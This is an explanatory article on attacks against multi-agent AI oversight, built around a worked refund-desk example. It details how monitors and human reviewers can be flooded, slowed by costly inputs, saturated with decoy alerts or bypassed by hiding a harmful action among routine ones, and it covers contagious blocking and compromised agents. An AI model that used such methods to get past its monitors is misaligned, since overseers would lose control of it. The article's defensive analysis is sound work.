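# Denial-of-service, agent compromise and man-in-the-middle attacks on multi-agent AI oversight

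## What is a multi-agent oversight architecture, and where can it be attacked?

A multi-agent system is a network of two or more AI agents that make their own decisions and affect one another, either by sending messages or by changing something they share, such as a database. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) defines it in roughly these terms, and adds that modern agents often exchange free-form text, whereas older distributed software used fixed commands. Such agents increasingly work in mission-critical environments, according to guidance on adopting them carefully that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) and five other national agencies published on 1 May 2026.

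A multi-agent oversight architecture is the arrangement of software and people that supervises such a network. Worker agents do the task. A monitor, often a language model, inspects their messages or actions and flags or blocks suspicious ones. A coordinator receives the alerts and decides how to respond, for example by quarantining an agent. A registry records the agents and their owners and enforces who may contact whom. Human reviewers judge the cases the software escalates. An "overseer" is any of the software components or people that supervise the workers.

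Making each agent safe on its own is not enough, because harm can arise when one agent hands work to another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a help-desk agent that passes a customer's case to a billing agent, along with a memory summary that an attacker has contaminated. An inspector who looked at only one of the agents would find nothing but routine tickets or routine refunds. Having every vendor build its own protection into its own agent also multiplies the work and makes the quality uneven.

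Attackers can also target the software and people that make up the supervising layer. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that overseer agents are not inherently robust, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats attacks on them as a distinct risk. OWASP (2025), a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes forged messages between agents, cascading failures and misled human operators in its list for agentic applications, and says early adopters have already encountered all of them.

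### The path of one message

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a small prototype in which three worker agents plan a trip to New York. A planner sets the task, a researcher supplies prices and travel times, and a vendor agent proposes bookings. All three publish to one shared channel, and a monitor called a Sentinel reads every message. It compares each message with fixed text patterns, counts how often the sender has written in the last ten seconds, and can also use a language model to score the risk.

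At one point the vendor agent publishes a proposal that contains a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. The proposal matches a pattern, and the language model gives it a high risk score. The monitor then sends an alert separately to the shared channel, any listening dashboard and the coordinator. The coordinator records the alert, applies its policy, quarantines the vendor agent and posts the decision on the shared channel. From then on, the coordinator's relay silently drops whatever the vendor agent sends.

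In the prototype's log, the alert came about ten and a half seconds after the offending proposal, and the quarantine came about fourteen seconds after the proposal. Before the quarantine, the vendor agent published two more messages, one with contact details for payment, and the other agents could read the injected text. The prototype was working as designed. Its monitor listened to the channel without holding messages back, so a delay of this kind is unavoidable.

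The travel prototype has no registry and no human reviewer. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a registry that an agent must ask before it can contact another agent. The registry checks the policy written by the other agent's owner and only then gives out the contact details. The paper is about *SAGA* (2025), a registry design that also issues the keys for each contact. The owner can also use the registry to revoke an agent. Where agents delegate work, a registry can enforce attenuation, the rule that an agent can pass on less authority than it holds but never more.

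*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the job of the people at the other end of the architecture as monitoring the system in its context, detecting risks or failures, and intervening when necessary. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes four ways of arranging this. A reviewer can check every output before it takes effect. A supervisor can monitor aggregate behaviour. An escalation pathway fixes in advance what triggers a case, who receives it and how fast they must respond. Override authority is the formal right to refuse, change or replace an output. An architecture with a coordinator relies mostly on escalation, so its reviewers judge what the software selects for them. *LAAF* also separates substantive review, in which a person questions the evidence, from ceremonial review, in which a person does little more than sign off.

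Nothing in the travel prototype monitors the monitor itself. Gosmar and Dahl point out that a monitor that crashes or stalls can leave the agents unprotected without any visible sign, and that a quarantine decision reaches only components that read the shared channel. They propose a common protocol through which monitors and coordinators would report their own state, but they have not yet measured how long a decision would take to reach every component.

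### Where the monitor sits

Gosmar and Dahl describe four placements, and the choice among them settles a good deal of what an attacker can gain.

A sidecar is a monitor that runs on the same machine as a single agent and intercepts that agent's inputs and outputs. It adds little delay and can block traffic. But every agent needs its own sidecar, and each sidecar inspects only one agent's traffic, so it can miss a scheme spread over several agents, as in the help-desk case. An attacker who takes over the shared machine may well control both the agent and its monitor.

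A gateway is a monitor through which all messages must pass. It can also block messages, and it gives the operator one place for rules and logs. But it is a bottleneck, and if an attacker floods it, the operator has to decide what happens to messages it can't check. A fail-open gateway lets them through, so the attacker's messages can go unchecked, while a fail-closed gateway stops them, which brings the system to a standstill. An attacker who controls the gateway itself is in an even better position, because every message in the system passes through it.

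The monitor in the travel prototype is a listener, meaning it receives all traffic without intercepting any. This gives it the broadest view, makes it the best placed to notice collusion, and adds no delay to the conversation. However, it cannot stop a message and depends on the coordinator to act on its alerts, so an attacker can make its detection useless by delaying or suppressing the alerts, without attacking the monitor itself. A listener also fails open by design, because the workers carry on if it falls behind.

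Operators can combine the three, with a gateway at the entrance and exit of the shared channel, sidecars on the sensitive agents and a listener covering the whole system. This closes some gaps, but it adds components to keep running and connections between them to secure.

Whether a monitor blocks messages or inspects them afterwards depends only partly on where it sits, because even a component on the message path can let a message through and save a copy for later. Blocking stops harmful content before it spreads but delays every message. Inspecting messages afterwards adds no delay and leaves a fuller record, but the harm may already be done. Gosmar and Dahl suggest blocking critical threats and auditing the rest. They cite measurements on a comparable pipeline in which the messaging protocol added about 7.2 milliseconds per handover, 0.11 per cent of the total running time, while nearly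 all the delay came from the language models. The delay from blocking therefore comes almost entirely from the method of inspection rather than the extra stop. In their own tests, a local language model needed several seconds per message, which is too slow for blocking interactive traffic.

A monitor's false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, also matters more when the monitor blocks messages. Each false positive then stops legitimate work, whereas in after-the-fact monitoring it only adds an alert for somebody to read.

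### The Federal Office's threat model

Security engineers usually begin with a threat model, a description of what an attacker can do to a given resource. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) presents one for human oversight. Five of the seven authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The paper starts from the premise that oversight is a worthwhile target because it is one of an AI system's safety mechanisms. It treats oversight like an ordinary IT application, mapping the data flows, listing what needs protecting, going through the threats and then looking for countermeasures.

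The data-flow diagram shows the oversight staff near its centre. The AI system sends them its operating data, and they send back interventions, such as a correction or a command to shut down. The staff pass this data to the oversight IT system (all the software they need for their duties) and receive decision support in return. Users exchange inputs and outputs with the AI system and can also report problems directly to the staff. Superiors, such as the organisation's management, send instructions and receive reports. An external advisory board supplies guidelines.

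This diagram has five privilege boundaries, which are lines where the rights of a person or process change. Ditz and colleagues count the right to intervene among these rights, which such diagrams usually don't. The boundaries lie between users and the AI system, users and staff, the AI system and staff, staff and superiors, and staff and the advisory board. There are also five privilege levels: advisory board, user, AI system, oversight staff and superior. The board has no rights inside the system. The boundary between the AI system and the staff matters most, because oversight works only while the staff have higher rights than the AI system. An attacker can enter at three points: the users' login, the staff's login and the superiors' access.

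What needs protecting? The model lists two physical assets, the staff's credentials and the users' data, and seven abstract ones. Three of the seven are the standard goals of computer security. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity that data and software are correct, and availability that the system works when somebody needs it. The other four come from earlier research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues into what makes oversight effective:

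- Epistemic access is the power to understand. The staff know enough about the AI system, and about the consequences of their own interventions, to notice when something is wrong.
- Causal power is the power to intervene, so that a command from the staff actually changes what the AI system does.
- Self-control means that the staff govern their own actions. Fatigue weakens it, and so does a threat from outside.
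- Fitting intentions means that the staff pursue the goals of oversight. A bribe can change that, but so can bad working conditions.

Ditz and colleagues analyse the threats using STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six threat types. The threat descriptions in the table follow those of Microsoft, which uses STRIDE in its software development. The violated properties follow a chart by Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's product teams with threat modelling. The last column gives the findings of Ditz and colleagues.

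| Threat type | What the attacker does | Property violated | Oversight assets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Uses another person's login or identity | Authentication | Confidentiality, integrity, self-control, staff credentials |
| Tampering | Alters data in storage or in transit | Integrity | Integrity, epistemic access, user data |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove | Non-repudiation | Every asset except availability |
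| Information disclosure | Exposes information to people without a right to it | Confidentiality | Confidentiality, staff credentials, user data |
| Denial of service | Makes a system unavailable or unusable | Availability | Availability, epistemic access, causal power |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights beyond those granted | Authorisation | Causal power |

As the row on denial of service shows, these attacks can affect more than availability. If the oversight IT system goes down, the staff lose the tools they use to understand the AI system. If they work on a different network from the AI system, an attack on their network also takes away their power to intervene. Ditz and colleagues give the example of an eye clinic where doctors check the diagnoses that an AI system proposes from retinal scans. An attack on the hospital's network disables the doctors' tools for checking. The scanner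 can run on its own, so emergency examinations can continue without effective oversight, although nobody chose to have the system fail open.

Some rows of the table are debatable. The entry for repudiation is long because Ditz and colleagues include bribery, coercion and prompt injection, reasoning that the culprit might later alter the logs. Microsoft's definition is much narrower. The entry for elevation of privilege seems too short, since an intruder who gains the staff's rights can presumably also read the users' data. The model doesn't estimate how likely or how harmful each threat is, which Ditz and colleagues leave to whoever analyses a real installation.

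The diagram is also limited for this subject because it shows a single AI system and no supervising agents. Monitors and a coordinator would have to go somewhere inside the oversight IT system. In the diagram, operating data reaches the staff before the software. When monitors filter the traffic, the data reaches the software first, and the reviewers' ability to understand it depends on whether the monitors and the links from them are sound.

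### Capacity, a member or a link

STRIDE sorts threats by what the attacker does. Sorting them by what the attacker has is more useful for choosing defences, because a defence mostly works by making one particular thing the attacker has useless.

A denial-of-service attack first threatens availability, because the attacker has enough capacity to make a component unavailable or too slow to be useful. The attacker may not need a stolen password or a special position, only the ability to send more than the component can process. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that many weak machines together can cause an overload that no single strong machine could. They add that a coordinating agent with a badly specified goal can direct other agents into the same kind of overload without any malice.

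Agent compromise means that the attacker controls what an agent or another component says and does. Its messages still arrive from the right sender over the right channel, but they are no longer true or no longer what the owner wanted, so integrity suffers first. Engineers speak of a Byzantine fault when a component may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different parties. The usual protection is a quorum, the number of members that must agree before a decision counts. How much harm one member can do depends on which others it can influence from its position in the network. If the attacker controls several members, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend the customary worst-case assumption that they all work together.

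In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker controls the link between two components and can read, change, delay or drop the messages on it. Reading messages is the easiest of these and breaches confidentiality. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a standard text for designers of internet protocols, calls reading alone a passive attack, and calls the attack active once the attacker writes to the network. An active attacker can alter a message, which threatens integrity, and can also record a genuine message and send it again, even without understanding it.

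The distinction between a member and a link is old. Rescorla and Korver assume that the attacker controls nearly the whole channel while the machines at both ends remain honest. They call protection "extraordinarily difficult" when one end has been compromised. Seventeen years later, Arkko and Farrell (2020) replied in *RFC 3552 additions* that a model concerned only with the channel may no longer match reality. AI agents strengthen their case, because a prompt injection can come from an authorized sender over a perfectly encrypted link and still take over the agent that reads it.

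An attacker can use one kind of access to gain another, or to launch a different kind of attack. In Rescorla and Korver's classic example, somebody who can only read a link captures a password, then logs in with it and acts as a member. A compromised worker agent can launch a denial-of-service attack by flooding the monitors with messages. If a monitor fails open, flooding it causes a loss of integrity as well as availability, because actions go through unchecked. A loss of integrity can also lead to a loss of confidentiality. Laws and colleagues describe a compromised registry that admits users without verifying who they are. Those users' agents can then act against others and access private information, with nobody to hold responsible.

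These attacks can be hard to tell apart from inside the system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that failed components are hard to detect and locate in multi-agent systems, and that weak authentication lets an attacker plant misleading evidence. A coordinator that receives no alerts cannot tell from their absence alone whether its workers are behaving well, its monitor is overloaded or compromised, or someone is dropping the alerts in transit.

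### A running example

Suppose a mail-order company runs its refund desk with six worker agents. Two read customers' emails, two look up orders and deliveries, one decides on the refund and one pays it out. Each sends about one message a minute on a shared channel, or about 360 an hour in total.

Three monitors read every message. They check payment orders before delivery and all other messages afterwards. They report to one coordinator, which can order the registry to cut an agent off from the others. If the coordinator acts only when two of the three monitors agree, the quorum is two. Doubtful cases go to two human reviewers, who can each examine about twelve an hour with proper care. A single monitor with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would produce 18 false alerts an hour from 360 harmless messages. If all of them went to the reviewers, only six of their 24 hourly reviews would remain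 for real problems.

The company has thirteen members that an attacker could take over. If every pair that communicates had its own link, there would be 45 links: 15 among the workers, 18 from workers to monitors, six from workers to the registry, three from monitors to the coordinator, two from the coordinator to the reviewers and one from the coordinator to the registry. The shared channel reduces the total to 21, because each worker and each monitor connects to it once. However, an attacker who controls the channel can read or alter nearly everything the workers send. There are three monitors and two reviewers, but the coordinator and the registry have no backup.

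## How can monitors and human reviewers be overloaded?

The refund desk's six workers normally send six messages a minute between them, and the monitors keep up. An attacker can make the monitors fall behind by sending more messages than they can read, by sending messages that take unusually long to inspect, or by starting a blockage that one agent passes on to the next. Human reviewers are even easier to overload because they work more slowly and get tired. In *Securing Agentic AI*, a threat model for AI agents, Narajala and Narayan (2025) list exhausted computing resources and saturated oversight as separate threats. They rate both as highly likely, but expect saturated oversight to do more damage and be harder to notice. They based these ratings on published literature and the opinions of a small expert panel, not on attacks against live systems.

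### Too many messages

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a condition for thorough human review. Suppose V outputs need review in a given period, each takes L of a reviewer's time, and the reviewers have C of time available. They can review everything thoroughly only if V × L is no greater than C. If it is greater, the organisation either leaves some outputs unreviewed or rushes every review, and it catches fewer errors either way. The same arithmetic applies to software monitors.

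If each monitor needs an assumed four seconds per message and the three monitors divide the messages between them, they can inspect 45 a minute. An attacker takes over one worker and makes it send 45 messages a minute, bringing the total to 50 with the other five workers' traffic. The backlog then grows by five messages a minute. After an hour, 300 messages are waiting, and a new arrival waits nearly seven minutes for inspection.

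Payment orders must wait for inspection, so honest customers' refunds are delayed by seven minutes. Other messages don't have to wait, so an instruction injected into one has seven minutes to take effect before a monitor reads it. After the flood stops, the monitors need almost eight more minutes to catch up.

The refund desk's monitors all read every message, so they clear only 15 a minute, fewer than if they shared the messages out. The compromised worker can therefore start a backlog by sending slightly more than ten a minute. At 50 a minute, the delay after an hour would be 140 minutes. This redundancy protects against a lying monitor, but it uses up capacity that could have absorbed a flood.

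Delays also begin well before the monitors reach full capacity, because messages arrive at irregular moments and sometimes bunch together. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to teams of people who check AI output. The average wait before service starts is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S

Here S is the average time one item takes, ρ is the share of time the server is busy, and c² measures how much the service time varies from item to item. If a monitor spends exactly four seconds on every message, c² is zero, and the average wait is 1.3 seconds at six messages a minute, 8 seconds at twelve and 28 seconds at fourteen. At fifteen messages a minute, the wait grows without limit. An operator who plans only for average traffic will therefore overestimate how much extra traffic it takes to slow a busy monitor.

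### Messages that are costly to inspect

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks in which a single well-formed input of ordinary size makes a model do a disproportionate amount of work. Counting messages reveals a flood, but filters that count requests or measure their size often let such an input through, and the model's answer can still be correct. Researchers have slowed guard models this way by placing the attack in the text the models were inspecting.

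The c² term in the queueing formula explains why a few such messages can cause long delays. Suppose traffic stays at six messages a minute, but one message in twenty, or 18 an hour, takes the monitor 40 seconds instead of four. The average wait rises from 1.3 to about 11 seconds, because every message that arrives behind a slow one has to wait for it. To cause the same delay with ordinary messages, the attacker would have to add about 400 an hour.

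Whether a slow monitor brings down the whole system depends on what surrounds it. Gu and colleagues give a first approximation for steps that run one after another. If inspection normally accounts for a share f of the total time T, and an attack makes it A times slower, the total becomes 1 + f(A − 1) times as long. The system misses a deadline D only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

Say the desk takes 20 seconds to handle a payment order, including four for inspection, and the payment provider times out after 60. Inspection would have to take more than 44 seconds, eleven times its usual length, before a single order failed. That margin is comfortable for one order, but it shrinks as soon as a queue forms, because the orders behind a slow one use up part of their 60 seconds waiting.

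### Blocking that spreads

Agents that communicate can also spread a blockage to one another. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li et al., 2025) describes an attack designed to do this, the contagious recursive blocking attack. The paper counts an agent as blocked when it keeps producing the same useless response instead of doing its task. That response keeps the agent blocked at the next step and can block any agent that receives it. In theory, the blockage eventually reaches every agent connected, directly or indirectly, to the first. The messages contain nothing obviously harmful, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has little reason to refuse them.

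Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on teams built with two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, using four commercial models of the time. They compared it with a simpler prompt injection without the recursive design. The table gives the range across the four models for different ways of connecting the agents, such as a star, in which all communication goes through one central agent.

| Connections | Agents blocked by CORBA | Agents blocked by the simpler attack | Turns until CORBA peaked |
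|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 78–88% | 43–45% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Cycle | 85–98% | 47–57% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Tree | 57–92% | 37–52% | 4.9–7.6 |
| Star | 92–98% | 72–82% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Random | 67–75% | 32–57% | 5.8–6.3 |

The star network was blocked most completely and most quickly, presumably because its central agent can infect all the others directly. Many oversight architectures also have one coordinator connected to everything.

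When all the agents shared one chat history, CORBA peaked in fewer than two turns, but its advantage was less consistent. With ten agents, it blocked 30 to 79 per cent of them in AutoGen and 36 to 92 per cent in Camel. In one case, with five agents running GPT-3.5-turbo in AutoGen, the simpler attack blocked 74 per cent and CORBA only 22. This makes sense if contagion mainly helps by reaching agents that the first message misses, since everybody on a shared channel like the refund desk's receives that message.

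The percentages are a poor guide to today's systems because all the models date from early 2025 or before. Zhou and colleagues measured blocked workers, not blocked monitors. A monitor that is a language model reads the same messages and could in principle be affected too, but their experiments do not show this. There is little evidence of this kind in general. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and found that most of the tested attacks were on single agents, with less coverage of complex teams and of the interaction between agents and people.

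A few blocked agents can stop a synchronous team, in which each step starts only when the previous result has arrived. Such teams often have a manager agent that hands out subtasks, waits for the answers and decides what comes next. If the manager stalls, the workers below it finish their current subtasks and then sit idle, although nothing is wrong with them. At the refund desk, the agent that decides on refunds has this role. Without its decisions, the agents that read emails and look up orders accumulate prepared cases, while the agent that pays has nothing to do. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, list cascading failures among the risks that developers cannot remove by fixing agents individually. A time limit on waiting helps, provided the designers have decided what the team should do when it expires.

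### What inspection catches, and how long it takes

The queue example assumed the figure of four seconds. Gosmar and Dahl measured the speed and accuracy of their Sentinel prototype on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. The attacks were 200 prompt injections, 100 attempts to extract data, 100 hallucinations (false or unsupported statements, and prompts meant to produce them), 50 misuses of tools and 50 identity attacks. They made the harmless half difficult by including security discussions, authorised data exports and messages that quoted attacks.

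They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are attacks, with recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags. A perfect F1 is 1. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.86. It caught 419 of the 500 attacks, a recall of 0.838, and wrongly flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 0.114. A detector using four fixed text patterns scored 0.38. It caught 130 of the 180 easy attacks and none of the other 320, and wrongly flagged 50 harmless messages that contained matching wording.

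The patterns took at most 0.035 milliseconds for 95 per cent of the messages, whereas Gemma 4 took 9.47 seconds on average. A smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, took 5.60 seconds. Both models ran on a single laptop, so an operator with better hardware could run them much faster. On that laptop, the refund desk's normal six messages a minute would keep Gemma 4 busy about 95 per cent of the time. By the queueing formula, a message would wait about 85 seconds before the model started on it.

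Adding the patterns to Gemma 4, so that either could raise an alert, caught no additional attacks and produced 27 more false alarms. The patterns did help Qwen3, because at its default settings that model flagged few messages, catching only 217 attacks and wrongly flagging 11 harmless ones. It flagged so few mainly because of the way it scales its risk scores. When Gosmar and Dahl adjusted the alert threshold on one half of the messages and tested it on the other, Qwen3's F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.80.

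These figures may not match results on real traffic. A language model wrote the messages, which may make them easier for another language model to classify. The easy attacks were mostly those that contained the patterns' wording, and Gosmar and Dahl designed the tool-misuse messages so that the patterns would not match them, so the patterns may do better on real traffic. The harmless messages were harder to classify than usual, so false-positive rates may be lower in practice. Nearly every conversation had only one message, whereas real attacks can develop over many.

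### A hundred attacks among ten thousand messages

Half of the messages in Gosmar and Dahl's test were attacks, a higher share than we would expect in any real system. Suppose instead that the refund desk handles 10,000 messages a day, slightly more than its usual rate would produce in 24 hours, and that 1 per cent of them are attacks. Gemma 4 would correctly flag about 84 of the 100 attacks. It would also wrongly flag about 1,129 of the 9,900 harmless messages (1,089 if the false-positive rate is rounded to 0.11). Only about one alert in fourteen would be real, compared with nearly nine in ten in the test. The model's error rates are the same in both cases, but here harmless messages far outnumber attacks.

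The desk's two reviewers can carefully examine 24 cases an hour, or 192 in an eight-hour day. At that rate, the 1,213 alerts would take them more than 50 hours. In one day, they can either read about one alert in six carefully or give each alert 47 seconds instead of five minutes. If they read carefully and pick alerts at random, they will see about 13 of the day's 100 attacks.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other detectors, assuming that the rates from the synthetic test hold.

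| Detector | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Attacks reaching careful review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.100 | 26 | 990 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.114 | 84 | 1,129 | 13 |
| Qwen3, default threshold | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.022 | 43 | 218 | 32 |
| Qwen3, adjusted threshold | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.041 | 69 | 406 | 28 |

Qwen3 at its default threshold misses more than half the attacks, but a careful reviewer still sees more than twice as many attacks with it as with Gemma 4. When reviewers can't check every alert, a low false-positive rate matters more than a high F1. The ranking would change if the coordinator could act on alerts without waiting for a person, because missed attacks would then matter more.

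An attacker can fill the reviewers' queue with harmless messages that look suspicious but break no rules. Narajala and Narayan call this attack oversight saturation.

### Tired and hurried reviewers

The calculation above assumes that reviewers are equally reliable all day. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer whose reliability falls as cases accumulate. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a floor of 20 per cent. A language model scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and escalated the riskier ones to this reviewer. Most of the actions were deliberately hard to judge.

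In one simulation, escalating every action to a reviewer was less safe than escalating only some. When the reviewer tired after 25 cases, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through if every action was escalated, and 42 per cent if the model escalated 64 per cent of all actions. When the reviewer tired after 50 cases, the figures were 39 and 22 per cent. In a second simulation, an attacker surrounded one harmful action with routine ones. Under a policy that escalated 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 of them gave the harmful action a 40 per cent chance of approval. Under a policy that escalated 26 per cent, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions, and by about 250 it succeeded as often as under the stricter policy.

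Turan says that the result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real people. Some of the assumptions look too pessimistic. The formula has no recovery during breaks, so at twelve cases an hour, each of the refund desk's reviewers would fall to the 20 per cent floor in the sixth hour. Other assumptions are too optimistic, since real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. The general direction is believable, but operators should not copy the exact optimal escalation rate.

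Review can also get worse even when reviewers aren't tired. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every minute spent on one item delays all the others, so a sensible reviewer with a long queue checks fewer items and spends less time on each. Missed errors later lead to corrections and complaints, which lengthen the queue further. At the refund desk, a wrongly approved refund could lead to a dispute with the bank, which the same two people would have to handle.

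*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes how human oversight can weaken over a longer period. People begin to trust the automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval make their decisions reflexive, and they may eventually lose the skills the job requires. This can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

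### Limits on messages, work and spending

The obvious defense against a flood is to limit how many messages each sender can send. If the refund desk allows every worker five messages a minute, one compromised worker can raise total traffic only from six messages a minute to ten. Three monitors can handle that whether they share the work or each read everything. But the limit has to be based on the monitors' capacity. Gosmar and Dahl's prototype raises an alarm when a sender publishes more than eight messages in ten seconds, so one agent could send 48 a minute without triggering it, which is more than all three of the desk's monitors can clear.

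Checks based on counting also flag honest persistence as an attack. In a separate test, Gosmar and Dahl ran a check on bursts, repetition and message length over 100 conversations. It detected 40 of the 50 hostile ones, but it also flagged all 25 harmless ones in which someone repeated a question for good reason. They recommend using such a check as a hint and letting the monitor or coordinator decide whether a conversation is hostile.

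Limits per sender fail when an attacker can create new senders. With ten extra identities, each allowed five messages a minute, the attacker can send fifty more messages a minute. The operator can add a limit on total traffic, but then honest senders compete with the attacker for the same capacity. Gu and colleagues report an experiment in which devices passed difficult cases to a shared server. A total limit cut the 99th-percentile response time for honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the server then rejected 52.1 per cent of legitimate requests from unidentified clients, up from 2.8 per cent. Reserving capacity for known senders avoids much of this damage, as long as only agents with verified owners can register.

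These limits don't stop a message that takes a lot of work to inspect, because it counts as one message like any other. The operator also needs to cap the work itself. Gu and colleagues stress that the cap must apply before or during the demanding step, since trimming the result afterwards saves no work. This is fairly easy with language models, because each piece of output takes one step of computation, so limiting the output's length limits the work of writing it. Gosmar and Dahl limited Gemma 4 to 400 tokens (word fragments) per verdict, and it normally wrote about 130. At its measured speed, the longest possible verdict would take about 29 seconds to write, which is roughly three times the usual time, while the refund desk's payment orders could tolerate eleven times.

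With a cap, the monitor may run out of tokens before reaching a verdict on an honest message that is long or difficult. Gosmar and Dahl planned to record such a case as unresolved instead of harmless, although none occurred. Gu and colleagues also warn that capping each step does not cap the total load, since an attacker can stay just below every cap and still overload the system.

Money can run out before computing power does. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker runs up the victim's bill. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied how this happens when an agent keeps the results of earlier tool calls in its context and pays to process them again at every step. If the initial prompt has P tokens and each result adds T, the total input over N calls is

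N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

If an agent starts with a 1,000-token prompt, adds a 500-token result after each call, and rereads everything on the next call, it processes 32,500 tokens over ten calls and 115,000 over twenty, about 3.5 times as many. A monitor that rereads the conversation with each new message has its token use grow in the same way, unless something limits how much of the conversation it receives.

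In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, while the most expensive harmless one cost 2.5 cents. Their defence is software in the host program that checks four limits before each new call to the model: the size of the prompt, its growth since the last call, the number of repeated calls and the total spent. It stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed, at each of three settings. In a live test, it blocked all ten attack-like sessions and let all twenty ordinary tasks finish. Only 17 of the 95 public tool servers and related projects that Zhang and colleagues examined in full had any of the four kinds of limit, and only one limited cost.

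A cap on a monitor's total spending can backfire. If the refund desk budgets for 10,000 inspections a day, the flood in the queue example uses them up in less than four hours, and no messages are inspected for the rest of the day. A separate budget for each sender is safer, because the compromised worker then exhausts only its own. The desk must still choose whether to let that worker's later messages through uninspected (failing open) or block them (failing closed).

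Running quick checks first can shorten the queue, but how much depends on what the checks can decide. Gosmar and Dahl tried a cascade in which two of the four patterns, chosen for their precision, could flag a message on their own while Gemma 4 classified the rest. Accuracy stayed the same, and the model processed 89 fewer messages out of 1,000. In the queue example, this would cut the 50 messages a minute to about 45.5, still just over what the monitors can process. Half of the test messages were attacks, so patterns that only recognise attacks would settle far fewer messages in ordinary traffic. A quick check shortens the queue much more if it can also clear messages, such as a delivery status in a fixed format with no free text.

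The cascade doesn't change the false-alarm example, because it produces the same 57 false positives in the test as Gemma 4 alone. Letting every pattern raise an alert would add about 535 false alarms a day without catching any more attacks, and the cascade avoids this.

### Protecting the reviewers' time

Fewer alerts should reach people. Reid and colleagues recommend triage by risk, in which automated rules handle minor, easily undone actions and people judge serious, irreversible or unusual ones. If the refund desk sends its reviewers only alerts about the agent that makes payments, and alerts are spread evenly over the six workers, the daily number falls from 1,213 to about 202, just above the 192 they can handle. The drawback is that reviewers look into an injected email only after it has led to a suspicious payment.

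Triage works better when it sorts actions by what they can do than by the kind of attack the monitor suspects. In the Sentinel test, Gemma 4 caught 44 of the 50 identity attacks but put only eight of them in the right category, labelling most of the others as prompt injections. Ordinary software can check whether a message orders a payment, and for how much, without a model.

Reid and colleagues also recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. The organisation tracks the age of the queue, how many approvals people give per hour and how long they spend on each case. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation slows the system down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. Without triage, the refund desk would have to cut its traffic from 10,000 messages a day to about 1,580 to stay within 192 alerts. A load limit therefore keeps reviews careful by slowing the work, and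 an attacker who can fill the queue can still bring the desk nearly to a standstill. However, managers notice a standstill more readily than they would notice reviewers spending only 47 seconds on each case.

Narajala and Narayan suggest spreading oversight over several independent reviewers, with joint approval for critical actions. This makes an attack that misleads or bribes one person less likely to succeed. But it can worsen overload, because requiring two approvals per case halves the number of cases the same people can handle. Joint approval therefore suits a small number of large refunds better than the general queue.

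An organisation can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing this count with how many the same people catch when they have enough time, which separates the effect of workload from that of case difficulty. The added cases need a clear right answer, because reviewers may disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

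Ten seeded errors a day would take up about 5 per cent of the refund desk's reviewing time. Over twenty working days, managers could use the 200 cases to estimate the detection rate to within about seven percentage points, though one day's result would mean little. If the rate falls as the queue grows, they have evidence that their reviewers are overloaded before an attacker exploits the overload. The test does not shorten the queue, so it is useful only if somebody has the authority to stop or slow the agents when the result is bad.

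## What should agents do when their overseer stops answering?

When a monitor is overloaded, crashes or loses its connection, the worker agents are left with actions that nobody has checked. If they fail open, they go ahead and act unsupervised during the outage, but if they fail closed and wait, anyone who can cause an outage can stop the work.

### One refund during an outage

Suppose a customer of the mail-order company reports that a $240 coffee machine arrived broken. The deciding agent approves the refund at 10:00, and the paying agent submits a payment order to the three monitors, which normally answer in about four seconds. Today all three are down until noon. The desk usually pays 20 refunds an hour, averaging $60 each.

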